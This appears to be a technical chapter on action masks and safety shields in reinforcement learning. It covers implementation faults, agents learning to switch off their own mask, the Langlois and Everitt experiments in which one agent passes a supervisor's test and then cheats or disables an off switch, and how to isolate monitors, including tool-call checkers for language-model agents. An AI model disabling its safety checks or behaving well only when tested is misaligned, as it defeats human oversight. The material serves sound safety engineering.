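### Blocking a safe action or allowing an unsafe one

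A mask that wrongly blocks an action usually reduces the agent's reward. In the ledge example, blocking the road as well as the ledge path would leave the walker with no way Home. In Craftax, blocking "descend" on the ladders would keep the player on the first floor. The designer may notice such errors because the agent gets stuck or receives less reward than expected. Smaller reductions are harder to notice if nobody knows the best possible return.

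Wrongly blocking an action can also be dangerous. If the mask blocked braking when the train was 200 metres from its end point, no other action would stop it in time. A designer therefore can't make a mask safe just by blocking every doubtful action, and has to check that a safe action always remains.

A single wrong permission voids the guarantee, because the induction proof requires every allowed action to stay inside the safe set. The practical cost depends on how often the agent takes the action and what happens next. If each step has an independent 0.0001 chance of a harmful wrong permission, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is

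$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.095,$$

or about 9.5 per cent. Over 10,000 steps it is 63 per cent. Keeping it below 1 per cent over 1,000 steps requires an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step.

Assuming independence can underestimate the risk, because a learning agent repeatedly exploits mask errors that increase its reward. If the mask wrongly allowed the ledge path at Start, a reward-maximizing walker would take it every time, so that one wrong entry would cause a fall on one walk in ten.

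When a mask relies on estimated probabilities, as learned validity classifiers do, the designer can weigh the two errors against each other. Let $h$ be the loss from allowing an unsafe action and $b$ the loss from blocking a safe one. If an action is safe with probability $p$, allowing it has the lower expected loss when

$$p > \frac{h}{h+b}.$$

A cut-off of 0.5 makes sense if wrongly permitting an action and wrongly blocking one cause equal losses. If wrongly permitting one causes 999 times the loss, the cut-off should be 0.999, and the probabilities must be accurate enough to support such a fine distinction.

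### Noisy and late observations

A correct mask can still allow an unsafe action if it receives the wrong state. Krasowski and colleagues note that a safety check works only if observations are accurate within known bounds, so the designer must also verify the system that produces them. If a position sensor can be off by 0.05 and the error carries over to the next step, the reachable radius in the one-dimensional example grows from 0.2 to 0.25. An action centred on 0.78 would then fail the test.

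When sensor noise has no firm limit, the designer can accept a small probability that a bound is wrong. Feng and colleagues set a limit on the shield's total failure probability, such as one in a million, and use up part of it each time the program estimates a bound from noisy data. Suppose the program makes 100 estimates, each with a failure probability of $10^{-8}$, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single measurement then needs a margin of 0.56, while the average of 25 independent measurements of the same quantity needs 0.11. The program must not choose measurements by their values, because keeping only the most favourable ones would invalidate the bound.

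Delay has a similar effect. Suppose the train's position and speed reports are half a second old, and the train may have been accelerating since. If it accelerates for another second before braking, it needs about 262 metres to stop, measured from the reported position, instead of 241. With a reported distance of 250 metres, a mask that ignored the delay would allow acceleration, and the train could overshoot by 12 metres. To prevent this, the program can work forward from the old report using the commands it has sent since, then compute the mask for every state the train could be in now.

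## What faults arise when the mask and the policy run in the same program?

A correct mask prevents disallowed actions only if the program applies it to the action that the environment executes. At each step, the program reads an observation and a mask from the environment. The network turns the observation into logits, and the program replaces the logits of disallowed actions. A sampler then draws a number, and the environment executes the corresponding action. Most reinforcement learning software does this in a shared runtime, where the mask and policy run in the same process, on the same machine, or with the same data and permissions. A fault at any of these steps can let a disallowed action through.

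### Masks from the wrong step

A mask is stale if it comes from an earlier step than the observation. Suppose the courier, who is allowed to damage one parcel per round, takes the track on the first delivery and damages one. The mask for the second delivery then allows only the road. If the program reuses the first mask, the courier can take the track again, with a 50% chance of damaging a second parcel.

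Such mix-ups can happen because programs often pass the observation and the mask separately. In the taxi problem, Gymnasium returns the mask in a dictionary of extra information, apart from the observation. SB3-Contrib, an add-on to the Stable-Baselines3 library, includes MaskablePPO, a masked version of PPO. In *Source code for sb3_contrib.ppo_mask.ppo_mask*, the program stores the last observation and gets the mask from the environment just before the network selects an action. In *Why does MaskablePPO does not mask with some logic with last observation?*, a user points out that the mask function receives only the environment, not the stored observation.

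In an ordinary simulator, the mask and the observation describe the same state, because nothing changes until the next action. A robot or a real-time game keeps moving, so the mask may describe a later state than the observation. This is less dangerous than a mask that is older than the observation, because the newer mask determines what the agent may do. But the program then stores the mask and the observation for training as if they described the same state.

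PettingZoo puts the observation and mask in one dictionary, which prevents mismatches between them unless a developer separates them. Elliot's *SB3*, a tutorial on training MaskablePPO to play Connect Four, removes the mask from the observation and fetches it again for the player whose turn it is. The code works because it also returns that player's observation. If it fetched the mask for the player who had just moved, it would pair one player's mask with the other player's observation.

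Automatic resets cause a similar problem. Training programs often start a new episode as soon as one ends, so the observation returned by the last step belongs to the new episode, as does any mask the program then requests. When a time limit cuts an episode short, MaskablePPO retrieves the old episode's final observation from a separate field and estimates its value. It needs no mask for this because its critic evaluates states, not actions. Masked Q-learning does need the old episode's final mask, which the environment no longer provides after the reset. Gymnasium's taxi agent avoids the problem by skipping the update on the last step, though this also discards the +20 reward for a delivery.

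### When every action is masked

At Ledge, a mask that blocks only immediate failures allows nothing. If the program gives all three logits the value $M = -10^8$, softmax returns

$$\frac{e^{M}}{e^{M}+e^{M}+e^{M}} = \frac{1}{3}$$

for each action, including "cross". If the environment ignores "road" and "ledge path" at Ledge, the walker keeps drawing until "cross" comes up, and the risk of a fall is the same as without a mask.

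Some programs add a large negative number to the disallowed logits instead of replacing them. Adding the same number to every logit leaves softmax unchanged, so a state with every action masked gets the unmasked policy. But if the number is so large that rounding erases the original logits, all the actions become equally likely. The code in *AttentionNet with action masking*, a thread on the Ray software forum, has this fault because it adds the most negative 32-bit floating-point number, about $-3.4 \times 10^{38}$.

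A mask that subtracts too small a number from the logits can fail even when some actions are allowed. In *Nan or Inf issue with ppo and action masking system*, a Ray user's model replaces the zeros in the mask with $10^{-10}$ and adds the mask's logarithm to the logits, which lowers a disallowed logit by only 23. If that logit was 20 higher than the only allowed one, the agent would still choose the disallowed action about 5 per cent of the time.

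If $M$ is minus infinity and every action in a state is masked, the softmax divides zero by zero and returns "not a number" (NaN). The effect of the NaN depends on the sampler. According to *Action masking error*, two users of RLlib, Ray's reinforcement learning library, separately traced illegal actions to NaN logits. The resulting action number was one larger than the size of the action list, so no mask has an entry for it. Their NaNs came from exploding training losses, and masking can't repair those NaNs because even one among the allowed logits makes the whole softmax undefined.

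Unity's ML-Agents, a toolkit for training agents in games, used to multiply the action probabilities by the mask and divide the results by their sum. When every action is masked, this divides zero by zero. The same can happen when some actions are allowed but their logits are so far below the highest one (about 104 in 32-bit arithmetic) that their probabilities round to zero. Elion's *Fix issue where NaNs are outputted by the policy when training Match3* subtracts a large value from the masked logits instead of multiplying by the mask.

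The masking function quoted by rllyryan (2023), in *What modifications do I need to mask the inputs*, converts $-10^8$ to whatever format the logits use. If that format is half precision, a 16-bit format that saves memory, the number doesn't fit, because half precision can't hold magnitudes above about 65,504. The result of an overflow can depend on the hardware. Red Hat's *Inconsistent overflow handling in `torch.clamp_min` between CPU and CUDA for float16 tensors* describes a PyTorch function, unrelated to masking, that raised an error on the CPU when given an oversized number but silently turned it into infinity on the GPU.

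If $M$ overflows to minus infinity, the mask still works wherever some action is allowed, but a fully masked state produces NaN instead of equal probabilities. A test in 32-bit arithmetic would not reveal this. Setting $M$ to −10,000 avoids the overflow, and the exponential of $M$ still rounds to zero. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has about the same range as 32-bit numbers, so $-10^8$ does not overflow in that format.

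Rounding errors can also crash a program whose mask is correct. SB3-Contrib's *Changelog* lists an April 2026 fix for a crash that occurred when masking large action lists because the rounded probabilities no longer added up to 1.

### Code that skips the mask

A developer can train an agent with a mask and then run it without one, without getting an error. SB3-Contrib's *Maskable PPO* warns that masks are "manual and optional" outside training, and the developer has to replace the standard evaluation functions with special versions to evaluate a masked agent properly. In SB3-Contrib's *Source code for sb3_contrib.common.maskable.policies*, the function that picks an action for a trained policy applies a mask only if the caller supplies one. During training, MaskablePPO raises an error if masking is on and the environment has no mask. In Huang and Ontañón's tests, agents did worse without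 the mask they had trained with.

The library's tool for checking custom environments also ignores the mask and tries a random action. That is harmless in a simulator but not if the environment controls a real machine.

Exploration can replace the policy's valid choice with a disallowed one. An epsilon-greedy agent usually takes the best action but takes a random one with probability $\varepsilon$. In PyTorch's epsilon-greedy module, the setting that locates the mask is empty by default, so the random action can be any on the list. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the safety mask (1, 0, 0) at Start, the walker would draw a disallowed action on 6.7 per cent of visits. Ray's own epsilon-greedy code avoids this by excluding every action with a value of minus infinity. But in *Epsilon Greedy exploration example*, a documentation bot on Ray's forum gave a user code that draws from the full list.

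A program can also mask random actions but leave the policy's actions unmasked. PyTorch's *ActionMask* restricts only randomly generated actions, so the policy network needs its own masked distribution.

Supplying a mask doesn't guarantee that anything uses it. *I try to use PPO with env with action masking* advises an RLlib user that the developer's own model must turn the mask into very negative logits. *Official action mask PPO example can't work* includes an April 2025 log in which RLlib warned that the user had set up a custom policy module without enabling the part of the library that runs it. Training started anyway, and the user's environment stopped with an error when it received action 51, which the mask disallowed.

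### Errors that allow everything

When a mask is missing or empty, the easiest fallback is often to allow every action. The Ray user whose model raised zeros to $10^{-10}$ also replaced any all-zero mask with all ones. In the function that rllyryan quotes, passing no mask removes the previous one and restores the original logits. Code that catches a failed mask calculation and continues with a mask of ones has the same fault.

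The agent in Gymnasium's taxi tutorial behaves inconsistently when the mask is empty, meaning that no action is valid. Its code for random choices would raise an error, while its code for the best choice would pick from all six actions. The tutorial's statement that the agent never selects an invalid action is true because the taxi always has at least one valid move, but that may not be the case if someone copies the code to another environment.

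Gymnasium's function for drawing a random action checks that the mask has the right length and contains only zeros and ones. If the mask is all zeros, the function returns the first action on the list. In the ledge example that is "road", but it would be "ledge path" if the developer had listed that first. The version for actions with several components does the same for each component.

### The right mask on the wrong action

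A mask is a row of zeros and ones, so its meaning depends on the order of the actions. Gymnasium lets a developer number actions from any starting point. If the actions are −1 (left), 0 (stay) and 1 (right), the mask (1, 1, 0) blocks "right". emrul (2023), in *spaces.Discrete*, reported that Stable-Baselines3 ignored the starting point and sent 0, 1 and 2 instead. Even with the mask applied correctly, a policy with this fault could choose the second entry, "stay", and send the number 1, which the environment would execute as "right", the blocked action.

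The order can also get mixed up when the actions form a grid. PyTorch can convert a 5-by-5 board into a list of 25 actions. Counting from zero, the square in row 1 and column 3 is number 8 if the program counts along the rows, but 16 if it counts down the columns. A program that builds the mask one way and reads the action the other way would block the wrong squares, except on the diagonal.

Some of these faults appear only after training begins. In *Can't get action masking to work with PPO agent from tf-agents?*, a user describes a mask that worked until the first round of training. After that, the large negative logits were in different positions from the zeros in the mask.

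### When one bad observation misleads both

A mask is most useful when it is right and the policy is wrong. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous action in 1 per cent of decisions, and the mask would wrongly allow it 1 per cent of the time. If these errors are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in 10,000 decisions. But a single fault, such as a bad sensor, can cause both errors at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If that happens in 0.5 per cent of decisions, a dangerous action gets through at least once in 200 decisions, or 50 times as often.

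The train in the previous section needs 241 metres to accelerate for a second and then stop. If the end point is 230 metres away but the sensor reports 250, that reading can lead the policy to accelerate and the mask to allow it, so the train can overshoot by 11 metres. Checking the mask twice doesn't catch the error if both checks use the same reading.

A learned mask can have the same weakness even with perfect sensors. Zabounidis and colleagues predict valid actions from the same network features that the policy uses. If those features don't distinguish a ladder from bare floor, the policy may choose "descend" in the wrong place and the predicted mask may allow it.

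A second sensor of a different type can reveal the error. Fulton and Platzer's model monitor, which compares each observed step with the expected physics, would detect a sudden 20-metre jump in the train's position. It would miss a constant 20-metre error present from the start, because each step would still match the physics.

### Masks that arrive late

Masked policies can also run in robot software, for example through ROS's *CXRLMaskablePPONode*. A robot may keep moving while the program computes a mask. If a controller makes 20 decisions per second and the mask takes longer than the available 50 milliseconds for one decision in a hundred, a mask is late every five seconds on average. The program can then wait, reuse the old mask or act without one.

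Waiting can be unsafe because the train's rule assumes that at most one second passes between decisions. During a longer wait, an accelerating train can pass the point where it could still stop in time, just as it can when its position report is old. The designer should therefore derive the rule from the longest possible delay, including the time for the network and for sending the command. If that delay has no firm limit, a separate timer can trigger a safe action that the program has prepared in advance, such as braking.

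### Which defence catches which fault?

The table compares three defences. A label is an episode and step number that the program attaches to each observation and its mask. A safe default is an action chosen in advance for when the mask is empty, missing or late. A boundary check tests the action again just before the environment executes it.

| Fault | Label | Safe default | Boundary check |
|---|---|---|---|
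| Stale mask | detects it | no help alone | blocks actions not allowed now |
| Fully masked state | no help | supplies an action | blocks the sampled action |
| Skipped mask | no help | no help unless the program notices | blocks disallowed actions |
| Wrong action order | no help | no help | works if it tests the action actually executed |
| Shared faulty observation | no help | no help | works only with separate data |
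| Late mask | detects a reused mask | supplies an action | works if the check is on time |

The label needs the episode number because step 0 of a new episode could otherwise match step 0 of an old one. A matching label shows only that the mask and observation come from the same step. The mask can still be wrong, and both can be out of date by the time the action takes effect.

A safe default needs the same proof as any other allowed action. Braking may be suitable for the train, but the walker at Ledge has no safe action to fall back on. PyTorch's example environment ends the episode when no actions remain, which works outside a simulator only if the system can safely stop. The mask is never empty inside a closed safe set, so an empty mask means the system has left the set or something is wrong with the mask or its inputs. The program should record every use of the default, or the fault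 may go unnoticed.

The boundary check covers the most faults because it works however the program arrived at the action. The environment that rejected action 51 had such a check. During testing, the check should raise an error, since that exposes the fault. On a running machine, it should substitute the safe default instead, and the substitution has to be reported to the learner, as with any correction made after the policy chooses an action.

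The check should compute the allowed actions from the current state instead of reusing the policy's mask, and it should test the command in the form the machine will execute, such as "right" rather than entry 2. It still misses errors in the safety rule itself and any changes between the check and the action. If it runs in the same program as the policy, it is reliable only if nothing in that program can alter or bypass it.

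## What if the policy can affect its own mask?

The safety proofs so far assume that every executed action passes through the mask and that the mask's rule never changes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* includes both among its assumptions. Alshiekh and colleagues stress the clear boundary between the agent and the shield. That boundary is part of the mathematical model, but when the agent and the shield share a runtime, the developers have to build it.

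A policy can make its mask fail without touching the mask's code, because its actions may change the mask's input without changing the danger. Suppose a robot's mask blocks movement towards any obstacle in the camera picture and treats an empty picture as free space. If the robot turns its camera away from an obstacle, the mask allows the robot to drive into it.

A policy can also affect the data used to build the mask. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that the program keeps updating with data from the agent. If such a shield didn't account for the weather, an agent that crossed the ledge only on dry days would generate data with few falls, and the shield might then allow the ledge path on wet days too.

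The third possibility is that the policy's process can write to the mask's code, memory or settings. A network that only outputs the index of a chess move can't do this unless there is a bug, but an agent that runs commands on the computer where its mask is stored may have many ways to do it.

### Why reward can favour switching the mask off

Suppose the walker in the ledge example has a safety mask that allows only the road at Start. A new action, "switch off", costs 0.5, disables the mask and leaves the walker at Start.

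| Plan | Average return | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| road | 1 | 0 |
| switch off, then road | 0.5 | 0 |
| switch off, then ledge path | 2.2 | 10% |

The best return rises from 1 to $2.7 - 0.5 = 2.2$. The walker can learn to switch the mask off by trial and error, without understanding what a mask is. At first, switching may seem only to lose 0.5. Once the walker has taken the ledge path a few times with the mask off, the estimated value of switching rises towards 2.2. Switching improves the return whenever its penalty is below 1.7, the difference between the ledge path's return and the road's.

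The deletion algorithm for closed safe sets misses this problem if it uses only the original states. "Switch off" leads from Start back to Start, which is in the safe set, so the algorithm allows it. The designer must therefore include the mask's status in the state, with separate states for "Start, mask on" and "Start, mask off".

Even that isn't enough, because the road still leads Home when the mask is off, so the algorithm would keep "Start, mask off" as a state with a safe action. The safety proof also requires the agent to take only safe actions, and nothing ensures that once the mask is off. The designer must therefore count every state with the mask off as a failure state. The algorithm then blocks "switch off" as well as "ledge path". With "switch off" as the fourth action, the mask at Start is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the best return is 1 again.

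This repair works only if the model includes the action and its effect on the mask. If the designer doesn't know that a command overwrites the mask's settings, the model will treat that command as harmless. Several commands may have this effect, and the model has to include them all.

A mask can also fail for reasons unrelated to the policy's actions. If every step carried a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash that disabled the mask, no action would be certain to keep the mask on, and the algorithm would delete every state in which the agent still had to act. The designer would have to accept a small risk or arrange for a crash to trigger a safe action.

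### How learning algorithms respond to changed actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen actions may differ from the executed ones. Its modified-action Markov decision process adds to the ordinary model a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that the environment executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. This probability is $\pi(a \mid s)$ when actions are not modified, and the masked policy's probability $\pi'(a \mid s)$ when a mask is applied. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, it also covers a supervisor who tests the policy in a simulator before letting it act.

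An agent can avoid modifications to its actions in two ways. It can move to states where the modifications restrict it less, for example by disabling an off switch. It can also adopt a policy that doesn't trigger them, for example by behaving well only during tests. Langlois and Everitt show that the learning algorithm determines which of these an agent has an incentive to do.

They compare Q-learning with two versions of Sarsa, which updates its estimates with the value of a particular next action instead of the best one. Virtual Sarsa draws that action from the agent's policy, while Empirical Sarsa uses the action the environment executed. They also include evolution strategies, which vary whole policies and favour the ones that earn more reward.

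| Algorithm | Response to modifications |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | ignores them for the current action but avoids states where they would lower later rewards |
| Evolution strategies | can avoid them in both ways |

The Q-learning target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, takes the maximum over all actions and doesn't contain $P_A$, so the solution is the same as in an environment without modifications. Virtual Sarsa reaches the same solution if its policy gradually becomes greedy (always taking the action with the highest estimate). Empirical Sarsa may have no solution to converge to.

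These convergence results require the environment to execute every action in every state infinitely often, and a hard mask prevents that. With accurate estimates, the Q-learning walker would value the ledge path at 2.7 even with the mask on, and would keep proposing it instead of switching the mask off. But the walker can't learn that value while the ledge path is blocked. If the table starts at zero, the estimate for the ledge path stays at zero while the estimate for "switch off" can rise to 2.2, so the walker learns to switch the mask off. Q-learning with a masked target also favours the switch, because its target includes only the allowed actions.

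### An agent that passes the test and then cheats

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on a small problem with a flawed reward. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10 per cent of the time it gets the other one. It can then complete the task honestly, for a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, or exploit the flaw for 1 point more. If the agent enters the real task, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets a reward of −3.

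All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the policy in the table. The average returns follow from the rewards, without discounting.

| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
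| Evolution strategies | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would average 1.8. Evolution strategies beat this with a policy that passes the supervisor's test, then exploits the flaw. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low returns, because their behaviour makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

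In two further tests, the agent had to reach a goal on a small grid. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled an off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its later actions would then be random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, because an algorithm that ignores a supervisor's interventions also ignores damage to its own ability to act. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

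A designer can get the right behaviour in both tests by treating the whisky's effect as part of the environment, which means recording the action the agent chose instead of the one executed. The designer must also choose which action to record when a program corrects disallowed actions. Recording the action the agent chose lets the agent learn how the correction affects its reward, and therefore what it could gain by removing the correction.

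These were small problems, and the experiments did not include PPO or other common deep learning methods. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter. *Discovering Agents* (2022) later redrew their model as a causal graph, showing that when the agent chooses, it observes the state but not the result of the modification.

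### Changing the incentive

Research on shutdown deals with the same incentive. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if shutdown yields zero reward from then on and continuing yields more, the optimal policy continues. *Human Control* (2023) describes one remedy, utility indifference, which adds a compensating reward tuned so that the agent gains nothing by avoiding or seeking shutdown. A reward of 1.2 for leaving the mask on would make the walker indifferent to the switch. Any smaller reward would leave an incentive to turn the mask off, so the designer has to know the value of the ledge path.

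*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, summarizes a proof that ordinary utilities can't express an absolute ban on ignoring a shutdown command, because no finite penalty outweighs every possible task reward. In the ledge example, any penalty above 1.2 for switching the mask off is enough, but that threshold depends on the rewards. The proposed solution is to give the stop command absolute priority over every other objective. A mask gives safety the same priority, but only while the mask is on.

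An agent that takes its filter into account can learn to work within it instead of trying to defeat it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robot policies with the filter they will use after training, and the policies learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. This is a good result if acting safely is the only way to avoid an override. If the robot could also switch the filter off, the rewards would determine whether it learned to act safely or to disable the filter.

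Switching a filter off can be especially dangerous if the policy has come to depend on it. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training 880 agents, with ten random seeds per setting. The table shows the share of successful runs for PPO agents trained with a monitor that could override them.

| Task | Penalty for overrides in training | Monitor on | Monitor off |
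|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Spacecraft docking, 2D | no | 92% | 34% |
| Spacecraft docking, 2D | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Spacecraft docking, 3D | no | 50% | 44% |
| Spacecraft docking, 3D | yes | 89% | 92% |

Dependence varied from seed to seed, and Hamilton and colleagues found it less likely when training included a penalty for overrides.

### What a monitor needs

Computer security has long dealt with programs that might try to remove their own restrictions. In 1972, a panel studied how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share a computer, even if one of them was malicious and could run any program. Its report, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposes a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism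 has to meet three requirements:

- It checks every request, without exception.
- No program can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson shows how an existing Honeywell system failed. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but lifted this limit while most of the operating system was running, even when the operating system was working for a user. The operating system therefore had to count as part of the security mechanism, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify.

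A mask that runs in the same process as the policy has similar weaknesses. Other code may skip or overwrite it, so a developer has to check the whole program to rule this out. Moving a learned mask to another machine would protect it from tampering, but if it is a large neural network, it would still be too complex to analyse completely.

### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect monitor can't enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) proves that monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties. These are rules that apply to each run separately. Any violation occurs after a finite number of steps, and nothing later in the run can undo it.

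"Never send a message after reading a file" is a safety property, but "Every user eventually gets access" is not, because a user who has waited a long time could still get access later. "No user waits more than ten seconds" is also a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it, because time keeps passing even if the monitor stops the program.

This explains why a monitor can't enforce the budget of a constrained MDP exactly. If the budget is an average of 0.05 falls per walk, a single trip along the ledge path doesn't show whether the walker takes that path too often. But a monitor can enforce a limit that applies to each run by tracking how much of the budget remains.

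Schneider's monitors can always respond by stopping the program. A physical system may not be able to stop immediately (a train's brakes need time to work), so its monitor has to act while a safe action still exists. Schneider also requires that the program can't write to the monitor's rules or stored state, and that the designer identifies every way to perform a forbidden action. For example, a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find.

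### A simple controller behind a complex one

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce runtime assurance, in which a monitor changes the commands of a human or automatic controller when necessary for safety.

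In the Simplex architecture, a form of runtime assurance, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when the system is about to leave its safe set. According to Crenshaw (2008), Lui Sha described this design in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Slides on the paper give the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated new flight controller and a second one based on the older 747's.

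Simplex suits learned policies because the designer doesn't have to verify the complex main controller. Hobbs and colleagues note that checking the safety mechanism doesn't get harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and doesn't have to be repeated when that controller changes. This advantage depends on keeping the main controller separate from the monitor. If the controller can write to the monitor's memory, the designer has to check after every update whether it does.

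Hobbs and colleagues also discuss whether a human operator should be able to turn the system off. A pilot may need to do so if the monitor malfunctions, but the switch then has to be somewhere a learned policy can't operate it. *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* uses virtualization, which makes one computer behave like several, to run normal functions and secure control in two separate environments on one processor.

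### Where should the mask run?

The developer can put the mask in the policy's process, in a separate process on the same machine, or on another machine. Pranger and Könighofer's shielding tool, for example, applies the shield through a software wrapper in the training code. The table assumes that the separate process runs under its own user account and that the policy's account can't change the mask's files.

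| Arrangement | What it protects against | What can still go wrong | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same process | bad choices by the policy | the policy's process can overwrite or crash the mask | little delay, but a large program to verify |
| Separate process | writes to the mask's memory and files | a flaw in the operating system or excessive permissions can expose the mask | a message for each action, and permissions to maintain |
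| Separate machine | faults in the policy's operating system as well | the network can fail, or an administrator's account can give access to both machines | extra hardware, more delay and a safe response to a lost connection |

Separation has long been expensive. Anderson estimated that the proposed security programme might cut the cost of running Air Force systems with classified data by 20 to 40 per cent. That cost included security clearances and terminal protection as well as separate computers for separate applications, so the estimate doesn't isolate the cost of the extra machines.

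A separate process can add fairly little overhead if the policy already has to ask the operating system to carry out its actions. A program normally opens a file through a system call, a request that transfers control to the operating system. Schneider points out that a monitor can check the request there with little extra work. Checking every instruction would be much slower. Another option is to insert the checks into the program before it runs, which avoids switching between processes but requires trust in the tool that inserts them.

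None of these arrangements helps if the policy can bypass the mask. A mask on a separate machine can't block commands that the policy's computer sends directly to a robot's motors, so the motors should accept commands only from the machine that applies the mask. That machine also needs its own source of sensor data, because a policy that can alter the readings can change which actions the mask allows.

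The same reasoning applies to language-model agents. The program that checks and executes an agent's tool calls should run under its own account and hold the passwords for the services it uses, so that the agent can't access those services without going through the program. If the agent can run commands under an account that can edit the permission list, one permitted command could remove all the other restrictions. The agent's account should have no write access to the list, and any change should require approval from a person whose account the agent can't use.
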